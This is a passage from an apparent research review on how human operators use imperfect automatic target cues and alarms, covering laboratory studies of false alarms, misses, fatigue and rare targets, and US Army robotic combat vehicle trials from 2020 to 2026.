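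Participants using the false-alarm-prone software agreed with 93% of its correct alarms and wrongly accepted 35% of its false ones. Those using the miss-prone software let only 5% of its misses pass. Watching the gauge continuously seems to have protected participants from the software's errors better than checking it hurriedly after an alarm.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance. The alarm sounded in 72 trials for one group and 8 for the other, so the noise may have disrupted steering. People also notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could damage their general trust more. Or participants may have been reading the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. That would be sensible when nine trials in ten had an alarm, although their decisions were no faster. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

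### Gunners who also operate a robot

The US Army had reason to study the same question because it planned an armoured vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner, but nobody whose only job was to operate the unit's ground robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner had the most time to spare but sometimes stopped looking for enemies in order to deal with the robot.

The Army Research Laboratory ran three simulator experiments in which people watched for targets near their own vehicle while operating a robot. In 2006, Chen and Joyner found that people detected fewer of these targets as the robot required more attention, and did worst when they had to drive it by remote control.

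In 2007, Chen and Terrence added perfectly reliable cues. A belt of vibrating motors around the gunner's waist indicated the direction of each enemy, and a display showed the same information. Most participants relied mainly on the vibrations, which left their eyes free. The cues improved performance on the gunnery, robot and communication tasks, but gunners noticed fewer of the civilians around the vehicle, whom the software did not cue. Even a perfectly reliable aid can therefore make an operator more likely to overlook things it isn't designed to find.

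Chen and Terrence then made the cues unreliable in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotic Operator's Tasks* (2008). They trained 24 students for about two and a half hours and gave each three 15-minute missions. The simulated vehicle followed a fixed route past ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians. The students turned a sensor with a joystick, fired on the enemies and reported the civilians aloud. Every 33 seconds, a synthetic voice gave them a reasoning or memory task, such as working out the enemy's direction from the robot.

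The robot task changed from one mission to the next. In one version, participants watched video from a robot that drove itself. In another, they also examined still images and marked targets on a map. In the third, they drove the robot with a joystick and marked its targets. Half the participants got false-alarm-prone cues, which pointed to all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. The other half got miss-prone cues, which pointed to only two of the ten enemies and gave no false alarms.

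| Share of targets found | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemies near the vehicle** | | |
| Watching the robot's video | 78% | 61% |
| Also examining still images | 55% | 53% |
| Driving the robot | 64% | 50% |
| **Civilians near the vehicle (never cued)** | | |
| Watching the robot's video | 33% | 58% |
| Also examining still images | 44% | 47% |
| Driving the robot | 32% | 41% |
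| **Targets seen by the robot** | | |
| Watching the robot's video | 91% | 91% |
| Also examining still images | 64% | 74% |
| Driving the robot | 77% | 64% |

Participants with false-alarm-prone cues overlooked between a fifth and nearly half of the enemies, although the software had marked every one. Those with miss-prone cues found at least half of the enemies, and they must have found most of those by searching on their own. They also found more civilians than the first group, which suggests that they searched more of the scene.

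Neither kind of cue was clearly better overall. The robot task had a more consistent effect. Participants rated their workload at an average of 61 out of 100 when they only watched the video, 70 when they also examined images and 78 when they drove.

### Self-reported attentional control

Chen and Terrence thought that differences between people might explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Before the missions, participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about how well they concentrate and switch between tasks. The table below shows the average share of enemies found by people with low and high scores, calculated from the complete data in the report's appendix.

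| Attentional control | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% | 50% |
| High | 60% | 62% |

People who said they had poor attentional control did much worse when the software missed targets. Chen and Terrence suggest that these people found it harder to do several tasks at once, so they depended on the cues whether or not the cues were reliable. People who reported good attentional control preferred to trust their own abilities. The two groups reported similar levels of trust in the software, so asking operators how much they trust an aid may not reveal how they will use it.

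Chen and Terrence also conclude that false alarms did more harm than misses to people with high scores, but the simple averages of 60% and 62% don't show this. They also divided participants by spatial ability, which produced eight small groups, two of them with only one person. Giving every group equal weight, as this kind of statistical test normally does, changes the averages for people with high scores to 53% and 70%, but much of that gap comes from three people.

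A similar result for civilians, reported as significant at the 5% level, is also weaker than it appears, because the printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. False alarms and misses may plausibly affect different people differently, but 24 students are too few to establish this.

### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

The experiment by Dixon and colleagues is the clearest evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses, since false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) found something similar in a task closer to ATR, reported in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. Their software looked for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone, and false alarms disrupted the operator's other work at least as much as misses did.

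Other results suggest that misses can do more harm than false alarms. When Wickens and Colcombe tested alerts for air traffic conflicts, miss-prone alerts hurt performance more than false-alarm-prone ones, and a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved performance. In the Army experiment, people with low attentional control did better with false-alarm-prone alerts. The student pilots in the eye-tracking experiment detected more system failures with miss-prone alerts but found fewer camouflaged targets.

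These experiments also differ from the choice a designer faces. Dixon and colleagues gave one group 32 false alarms and another group 32 misses. A designer who lowers a threshold in the field trades a few misses for many false alarms. In the earlier worked example, each extra dummy found added about 240 false alarms. Even if one false alarm does less harm than one miss, that many could still overwhelm the operator.

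The participants could always look at the gauge and catch what the software had missed, which an operator controlling several drones usually can't do. The experiments also measured detection and steering without giving extra weight to the harm from overlooking a survivor.

### The cry-wolf effect

Researchers call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) review earlier work in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* and describe how frequent false alarms lower trust, after which people respond more slowly or not at all.

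A slower response isn't necessarily a mistake. Dropping everything to look at an alert makes sense if

precision × cost of delaying a real alert > cost of the interruption

If 56% of alerts are real, looking immediately is worthwhile when a delay in checking a real alert would do at least 1.8 times as much harm as the interruption. If only 10% are real, that threshold rises to ten times. An operator who finishes steering a robot away from a ledge before checking a doubtful alert may be making the right choice.

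This explanation fits the student pilots. During quiet flying, when checking took little more than a glance, pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts detected every failure and responded in 3.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts and 7.2 seconds for those with no alerts. The long delays appeared only when pilots had to interrupt the inspection of a target.

But rational caution can't explain all of the harm. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, participants whose software was prone to false alarms did worse at both tasks than participants with no software. They could have matched the unaided group by ignoring the alarm, unless the sound itself distracted them.

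People also misjudge alerts when false alarms aren't especially common. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to sort products by length with help from software that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They designed the task so that an unaided person would do worse than the 90% software but better than the 70% software. Participants followed the 90% software too little, and they followed the 70% software although they should have ignored it.

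Telling participants after each decision whether they were right helped them make better use of the good software but didn't stop them from following the poor software. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that participants thought of the task as teamwork and felt that the software should always have some influence on the decision. Operators in the field often get no such feedback, because nobody checks a spot after they reject an alert there.

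In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with software that had a d′ of 3 and displayed a confidence score. They still performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient models of cooperation, and they used the software's help less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's help. Showing a confidence score therefore does not guarantee that operators will give an alert the right weight.

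Operators can also follow wrong advice from software that is usually right. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which software diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

Poor alerts from one source may also affect how people treat alerts from another. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 people two gauges whose alerting aids differed in reliability, while they did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. The results suggest participants did not judge the aids separately. If the same holds for robot teams, one robot with a badly adjusted camera could make the operator slower to check alerts from all the others.

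### The 70% estimate

One figure from this research has become a common rule of thumb. In a review of earlier experiments, published in its final form in 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an alerting aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than no aid. Chen and Terrence add that operators often ignore alerts below this level. It is tempting to apply the rule to a robot team whose alerts are 90% false, but reliability has a different meaning here:

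reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all events

It is the share of all the software's judgements that are correct, including those where it correctly gives no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The next table compares the two measures for the software in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues and for the invented drone detector from the earlier example.

| Software | Reliability | Recall | Precision |
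|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 100% | 56% |
| Miss-prone | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Invented drone detector | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| Software that never raises an alert, on the same flight | 99.7% | 0% | none |

Two aids with the same reliability can have very different precision. When targets are rare, reliability is nearly useless as a measure because almost every judgement is about a view with no target in it. The invented detector has a reliability far above 70% although nine in ten of its alerts are false, and software that never alerts would have a higher reliability still. The two measures agree in special cases. Wiczorek and Meyer's poorer software had a reliability and a precision of 70% because half of the products were faulty and it missed faulty products as often as it flagged good ones.

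Reliability also depends on what the researchers count as an event. In the eye-tracking experiment, 60% reliability meant four errors per ten failures. The researchers did not count the long periods when the gauges were normal and the software was silent. Including them would have raised the figure without changing what the pilots experienced.

Even in laboratory tasks, 70% isn't a sharp boundary. Alerts that were 60% reliable helped the student pilots respond faster during quiet flying but slowed them down when they were busy. Wickens and Colcombe note that people often keep depending on aids that are less than about 75% reliable. The Army experiment can't test the 70% rule because it had no group without cues.

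### Alerts in experiments and in the field

The alerts in these experiments were far more reliable than those from real robot teams. The next table compares the experimental alerts with those from the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge.

| Alerts | Share real | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 56% | 108 |
| Chen and Terrence, false-alarm-prone | 56% | 72 |
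| CoSTAR, prize run | 8% | 52 |
| CSIRO Data61, prize run | 14% | 203 |
| CSIRO Data61, first preliminary run | 7% | 376 |

The laboratory software flagged 80% of the events without a target, making it a much worse detector than the hypothetical drone detector, which flagged 2% of empty views. More than half of the software's alerts were still correct because half of all the events contained a target.

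It is hard to predict how operators would respond to alerts that are mostly false. The cry-wolf effect could be stronger, since each alert is less likely to be worth an interruption. But a supervisor who depends on alerts to find nearly everything can't safely ignore them, whereas the participants in these experiments could read the gauges or search the scene themselves. The robot competition also gave supervisors a list of alerts to return to later. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues had at most one alarm per trial, so no backlog could build up.

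Most participants were students with about an hour of test time, far less practice than the operators in CSIRO's 16-mission study had. Many of the groups had between 8 and 12 people. Experienced operators may learn which false alarms are easy to dismiss, but they may also become more cynical about alerts. In one of the larger experiments, Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), 131 people did surveillance tasks with several simulated aircraft while the reliability of the software varied.

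### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Experiments on how many vehicles an operator can handle have found very different limits because the work per vehicle differs. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected missiles in flight while answering messages. Performance began to decline above 16 missiles, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. The limit was lower in studies where each vehicle needed more manual control.

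*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the task and the display matter. One experienced military drone operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft, checking that they were working properly and staying on course, but could control the missions and cameras of no more than three.

Porat and colleagues first had five operators compare readings from five aircraft with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Each aircraft took about five minutes, and the operators couldn't imagine handling a sixth. The researchers then showed all the readings on one screen and marked abnormal ones. The time per aircraft fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft. The same five people took part in each stage, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

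Marking an abnormal engine reading is much easier than deciding whether a dark shape is a person, so a limit of 15 aircraft can't be applied to a search with thousands of ambiguous pictures. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody et al., 2022) cites an earlier simulation in which an operator with only four drones was overloaded for most of the mission, especially when there were messages to deal with.

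Rebensky and colleagues analysed data from 41 people who each worked with four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers, and either the participant or the software labelled the soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. The four conditions differed in how much the software decided. In three, the participant had to confirm every label. In the fourth, the software's label stood unless the participant changed it. The experiment did not vary the false-alarm rate, so it can't show how many drones a person could supervise at different rates.

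Two more recent studies also did not set out to vary the false-alarm rate. Barr and colleagues ran a simulation with six drones in 2025, and Hunt and colleagues varied the size of a robot swarm in 2026.

Adding a second operator may work better than trying to raise one operator's limit. When Porat and colleagues compared a single operator with a team controlling the same number of vehicles, the team generally did better. The single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because team members then had to spend time coordinating.

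## Experiments on searching images with automatic target cues

In many of the experiments on alerts, participants could confirm a warning by reading a gauge. Checking is harder for a search drone's operator, because the software only marks a place in an image and the operator must decide what is there. Researchers call this mark a cue.

People can examine only a small part of a picture in detail at once, so without help they look from place to place until they find a target or give up. A cue speeds this up if it marks the target, because they look there first. If the target is elsewhere, checking the cue takes time, and they may give up before they find the target. They may also stop after confirming one marked target because they assume the software has marked any others.

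A cue may also lead people who trust the software to accept weaker evidence that the marked object is a target. This helps when the cue is correct, but it also makes them more likely to mistake a marked rock for a vehicle.

### True and false cues in radar images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a test of cues for the US Air Force, using radar images taken from an F-15 over Florida. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck with a similar layout and a communications van. Twelve volunteers, nine of whom had searched radar images in earlier experiments, clicked on the spot where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw 180 images with four white boxes around the cueing software's best candidates, and the same 180 without boxes. They could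 switch the boxes off or choose a spot outside them.

The software flagged as many as 51 places in a single image. See and colleagues showed only the four highest-scoring ones, because earlier work suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms.

Overall, participants found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without cues. The results differed depending on what the boxes marked, as the table shows. Times are for correct answers only.

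| Cues | Open ground | Beside a tree line | Among scattered trees | All sites | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| Four false cues | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Launcher and truck marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

When all four cues were false, participants were significantly less accurate than without cues and took about 50% longer. They were most accurate when the software marked all three vehicles. See and colleagues concluded that an unreliable aid can be worse than none.

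The software marked the launcher in both of the last two rows, so the difference must come from the other boxes or from the images themselves. See and colleagues suggest that people trust software more when the objects it marks by mistake are at least vehicles. A simpler explanation is that the instructions described three bright spots close together as the best sign of a target, and boxes on all three vehicles would have marked exactly that pattern.

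The harm from false cues is less certain than it looks, because the row without cues covers all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60. Images in which the software failed to mark any vehicle may also have been harder for people. Overall accuracy was the same with and without cues, as it would be if the cues had no effect and the three sets of images differed only in difficulty. On open ground, every participant got every image with four false cues right, which suggests that those images were easy, not that false cues help. A fairer test would compare accuracy on each set of 60 images with and without cues, but See and colleagues do not report that comparison.

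Clutter had a clearer effect. Without cues, accuracy fell from 95% on open ground to 63% among scattered trees, and correct answers took more than twice as long. The trees never hid the vehicles, so the difficulty probably came from the trees' own echoes and shadows. Good cues appeared to help most among the trees, raising accuracy to 82%.

Cues could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Among the trees, marking the launcher and the truck raised average confidence from 3.1 to 4.3, although accuracy was 53%, ten percentage points lower than without cues. Some participants may have chosen the marked truck, but the results don't show which wrong objects they picked.

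*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) was a follow-up without cues that gave ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images. Heavy clutter again reduced discriminability, speed and confidence. Adding up to four cargo trucks did not change how often operators found the launcher or raised false alarms, possibly because the trucks did not look enough like it.

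### How many false cues people can use, and how many they accept

Two older experiments, both summarised by See and colleagues, varied the number of false cues. In a simulation by Jauer and colleagues (1986), people found 67% of the targets without cues. With cues, they found 93% when there were no false alarms, 90% with one false alarm per image, and 67% with three. Fulkerson (1980) always marked the true target and added one, four or eight false marks. People performed significantly better than without cues only when there was one false mark, although the results for one and four false marks did not differ significantly.

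These results suggest that cues stop helping once an image has more than a few false marks. The exact limit probably depends on the task, since some false marks are much easier to dismiss than others, but it is far below the 178 false alarms per image that one network produced in sonar tests.

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, asked what error rates users would accept. Observers looked at infrared images on which a simulated ATR system had marked possible targets. The system found 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the targets and raised between 0.167 and 1.5 false alarms per square degree of the scene. Observers saw 30 images for each of the 16 combinations of detection rate and false alarm rate. They rated the system's apparent performance and tactical value, then saw where the targets really were.

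All 16 versions received some credit for tactical value, but none scored much above 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50. They found 70% or 90% of the targets with 0.167 false alarms per square degree (at most one per image). In a second experiment, reducing the false alarm rate to 0.067 did not raise the ratings further. Becker and colleagues concluded that such a system has obvious tactical value only if it finds at least 70% of the targets with at most 0.167 false alarms per square degree.

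These thresholds describe what users said they valued. Observers judged the software's marks but did not search for targets with and without them, so the ratings can't show whether the software would have improved their performance. Preferences can also differ from performance. Fulkerson's participants were most comfortable with a moderate number of false marks and were disconcerted by too few, but only the version with the fewest false marks significantly improved their performance.

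The false-alarm threshold also doesn't apply to every camera, because the infrared images covered only a few square degrees. At the same rate per square degree, a wide-angle robot camera covering 60 by 40 degrees would produce about 400 false alarms per picture, too many for any operator to check.

### Cues across several videos

An operator with several drones has to choose which video to watch as well as where to look in it. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, first studied this without cues. They showed 24 people one-minute videos from a small aircraft, with one, two or four on the screen at once. Participants found about 75% of the targets regardless of the number of videos. Their average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 4.8 with four, but the rate per video hardly changed.

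The second experiment added cues and made the search longer. Eighteen people watched five-minute videos of simulated flights over streets. Each video showed 250 parked vehicles, and the targets were ten sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. One group had no cues. For the second group, the software marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles in each video. For the third, it marked six targets and five other vehicles.

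| Targets found | One video | Two videos | Four videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Poorer cues (6 of 10 targets marked) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Better cues (9 of 10 targets marked) | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |

Neither kind of cue affected how many targets participants found, and neither significantly reduced their workload. Participants found fewer targets when they watched more videos, and their average workload rating rose from 11 out of 100 with one video to 56 with four.

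Carretta and colleagues give two likely reasons. People found nearly all the targets without help, which left little room for improvement. And the cues were visible only to someone already looking at the right video, so participants still had to scan every screen. Carretta and colleagues suggest using sound or vibration to direct the operator's attention. With only six people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

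The results show that cues do not always stop people from looking elsewhere. With four videos and the poorer cues, participants must have found at least 74% of the unmarked targets, even if they found every marked one. But these targets were easy to recognise, and participants had no other duties. The gunners in the Army experiments, who also operated a robot, missed many more of the people the software had not marked.

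A third experiment, again without cues, compared small and large video windows. When 16 people watched four videos, they found 68% of the targets with either size but raised more false alarms with the small windows (an average of 3.3, compared with 1.9). Shrinking the windows to fit more drones on a screen may therefore lead operators to raise more false alarms themselves.

### Fatigue and undersea threats

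In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested automatic cues with people trained for the search task. They analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel who searched sonar images of real seabed for computer-generated, mine-like threats. Each session's images contained five targets of the main type and five of other types.

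Participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without cues in one of the first two sessions and with cues in the other three. In the cued sessions, the software drew a dashed circle around each possible target, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

Rested participants found 79.4% of the main targets with cues and 78.7% without. Scoring was slightly stricter with cues, because participants got no credit for a target if they rejected a correct cue for it, and this could have hidden a small benefit. Sessions averaged 103 minutes with cues and 89 without, but the evidence for a real difference was weak.

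Participants judged the cues for themselves, rejecting about 20% of the correct ones and accepting about 24% of the false ones across the three cued sessions. There was no sign that cues increased false alarms overall, so the experiment doesn't show that a circle made ordinary objects look more like targets. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues do not say how accurate the cues were, which makes the results hard to compare with those from other systems.

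Staying awake had little effect on detection but did affect how well participants judged their own work.

| Sessions with cues | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the software (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The score fell because tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat, so a tired operator might find as many mines as a rested one but send divers or vehicles to more harmless objects.

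The steady detection rate doesn't show that cues protect people from fatigue. Nobody did the task tired and without cues, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that performance did not decline overnight without cues either. Because the sessions always came in the same order, practice may have offset fatigue. Repeated false cues, rather than lack of sleep, could also explain the loss of trust.

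### The low-prevalence effect

In most of these experiments, people knew they would find targets fairly often. In a real search, an operator may look through hundreds of images without a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

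People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one and typically raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The rule that sets alert thresholds by weighing misses against false alarms also becomes stricter as targets get rarer, so people's shift is harmful only if it goes further than the consequences of a miss justify. People may also give up sooner on each picture when they expect to find nothing.

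Experience does not seem to prevent the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Breast screening is a useful comparison because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

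The effect may be smaller in the field than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when participants were told after each picture whether they had been right, and operators rarely get this feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results. On the other hand, few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, while a drone's camera may record thousands of empty images for each person it captures.

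### Whether cues make up for rare targets

Cues could reduce the effect by making targets less rare among the things the operator has to judge. With the invented drone detector from the earlier example, about 1 view in 360 contains a dummy, but 1 alert in 10 is real, so an operator who checks only alerts finds a target much more often than one who looks through every view. One in ten is still rare, however, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at that rate or below. The comparison is rough, because those people had to find the target as well as recognise it, whereas an alert shows the operator where to look.

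The effect of cues on searches of medical images also depends on whether the cues are correct. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that in earlier research correct cues improved searches for rare cancers and incorrect cues made them worse. Kunar compared showing the cues with the image and showing them only after participants had searched it themselves. Participants missed fewer cancers when they searched first, with no increase in false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the cues, they seldom did.

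Searching an image before checking the software's alerts makes sense for a radiologist with one image to read, but an operator whose drone takes a picture every two seconds has to start from the alerts.

### The cost of checking

The undersea experiment shows that a human check does not fully correct software that flags generously. The trained searchers accepted about 80% of real alerts and 24% of false ones. Suppose that the operator of the invented drone detector accepted alerts at the same rates. The software flags 40 of the 50 dummies and raises 359 false alarms. After the check, the operator would report 32 dummies and about 86 false alarms. Precision would rise from 10% to 27%, but recall would fall from 80% to 64%.

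With the same discriminability, a stricter operator who accepted only 5% of the false alarms would also accept only about 46% of the real alerts. The reports would then include about 18 dummies and 18 false alarms, so half would be correct, but the search would find little more than a third of the dummies.

These rates come from sonar, and a dummy on open ground may be much easier to judge. Operators would still have to trade missed targets against false alarms when an alert is ambiguous, and the low-prevalence effect makes them more likely to reject such alerts. CoSTAR's operator, who rejected a real backpack but reported no false objects, may be an example. A search team should therefore measure recall after the operator's check.

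## Reports from military trials, combat and rescue searches

An army or rescue team could judge its target recognition software by counting the targets its operators found, the false alarms they rejected and the hours they spent checking. The US Army has tested such software on armed robots since 2020, but its officials have mostly described the results in general terms. The fullest official accounts of an automated weapon system's mistakes concern two friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003.

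### The 2020 trial at Fort Carson

In July and August 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested four experimental Robotic Combat Vehicles, old M113 troop carriers fitted with electronics for remote control. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*, a news report based on a call with Army officials and soldiers, reports that they controlled the robots from two modified Bradley fighting vehicles up to 2,000 metres away. The soldiers practised scouting ahead of a larger force, so that a robot would meet the enemy first.

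Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who was in charge of modernising the US Army's armoured vehicles, told reporters that the target recognition software "works while stationary" (Roque, *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*). The Army still had to work out how to use it on the move and how to pass its results to the gunner. On a moving vehicle, the weapon and its sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture.

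Coffman did not say what counted as working. Software might pass an informal test if it found every enemy vehicle but also flagged 50 bushes, or if it raised no false alarms but missed half of the vehicles. Still, his remark suggests that the software suited a robot standing guard better than one driving towards the enemy.

Other remarks from the trial were more enthusiastic. Lacdan (2020), in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, an article by the Army's own news service, quotes Coffman as calling the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional". He may have meant the soldiers watching the robots' cameras as much as the software. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, reported that Coffman also called one of the recognition systems "a leap-ahead capability" trained on synthetic (artificially generated) data.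 Tests of older software had shown that artificial scenes can give a misleading false-alarm rate, so supporting his claim would require a count of false alarms on real ground.

### Workload and trust at Fort Carson

Each robot needed two people, a driver and a gunner who also operated the sensors. Major Corey Wallace, one of the officers running the trial, told reporters that these crews had "a lot on their plates" because they were using the vehicles to fight, sending reports and coordinating the evacuation of casualties. The Army considered adding an experienced sergeant to oversee each pair of robots, making five people for two robots. Its goal for 2035 was one person for 12 robots.

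That goal would leave the operator little time to deal with false alarms. If each of the 12 robots raised ten alerts an hour and each check took 7.5 seconds, the operator would spend 15 minutes of every hour checking alerts. The operator would also have to help any robot that got stuck and decide whether to fire.

Sergeant Scott Conklin, a vehicle operator, said a two-person crew could handle the extra work, but that the frenetic pace of operating with all-round cameras made it challenging. Later in 2020, according to Defense Daily, the Army asked companies for new ways to reduce the mental burden on the robots' operators. Neither statement shows how much of the burden came from false alarms, and watching several camera feeds would be tiring even if the software made no mistakes.

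*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022), from the Army Research Laboratory, reports the gunnery scores of four robot crews from the trial in seven engagements each. The crews reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures were by the least experienced crew, which was slow to identify and fire on targets.

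The soldiers nevertheless had little trust in the equipment, as the average ratings show.

| Rating | Robot drivers | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and related systems (0–100) | 26 | 51 |
| The robot is intelligent (1–7) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| The robot is safe (1–7) | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1–7) | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training on the automated systems. Brewer and colleagues attribute this partly to the novelty of the equipment and to technical faults, including display problems. Only eight soldiers drove the robots or operated their guns, and their ratings varied widely. The questionnaires covered whole vehicles and groups of systems, so the low scores don't show how soldiers judged target recognition in particular. False alarms may have contributed, but Brewer and colleagues do not report how many there were.

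Soldiers who distrust an aid can still find targets themselves, as gunners did in the laboratory experiments, so the good gunnery scores don't show how much the software helped either. To measure that, the Army would have had to run the same engagements with the software switched on and off.

Lacdan writes that a third party would evaluate the crews and robots and that the Army's senior leaders would receive the findings. Those findings could include error rates, but the public articles about the trial do not.

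### The 2022 trial and the end of the programme

The second trial, at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022, was three times as large. Soldiers used 12 robots and six control vehicles in mock operations against another Army unit. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), an official account, lists the Army's lessons from Fort Carson. The robots needed a more dependable radio link, steadier sensors and weapons, and better autonomous driving. A two-person crew could drive, shoot and communicate, but needed technology to reduce its mental burden during long operations.

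The call for steadier sensors fits Coffman's account of the problem of recognising targets on the move. Aliotta does not say whether the 2022 robots still had this problem, and gives no figures for detections, false alarms or workload. The article came out as the trial was ending, before engineers had begun to analyse the soldiers' feedback. One technician said soldiers were starting to feel comfortable using the robots for risky scouting missions. This is more encouraging than the 2020 ratings, but it is one person's impression.

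Driving remained a problem after that. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes an Army official saying off-road autonomy required "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in". An operator who must keep taking over the driving has less time for alerts, so poor driving software can make a tolerable number of false alarms unmanageable. By then the Army had also cut its plans from three types of robot to one.

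In May 2025, the Army told its staff that it expected to stop developing the vehicle. Breaking Defense reported this in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, citing an internal email from a general and several unnamed sources. One source said that the Army didn't want to commit to a single company and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Two senior defence officials confirmed the cancellation to Defense Daily, which reported it in *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. Since the stated reasons were cost and the choice of supplier, the cancellation is not evidence that false alarms had made the robots unusable.

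The Army soon looked for a cheaper replacement. In August 2025, it asked companies about a commercial ground robot, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. The Defense Post's *US Army Seeks Ground Drone Prototype for Brigade-Level Support* gives a price limit of $650,000 and lists tasks such as carrying supplies, following troops and guarding an area.

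By July 2026, the Army had also restarted the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in some form. Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) reports that the Army's priorities for autonomous machines were now clearing paths through obstacles and minefields, delivering supplies, and firing artillery and similar weapons. Supply robots have less need to spot enemies than armed scouts do. A robot guarding an area would still need to tell people from clutter, but it could do so while standing still, which is when the 2020 software worked.

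### Claims about newer Army software

Work on target recognition continued separately from the vehicle. In August 2025, soldiers still had to search video from small drones by eye, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025). The C5ISR Center, an Army laboratory for sensors and communications, was trying to add software that would find targets faster.

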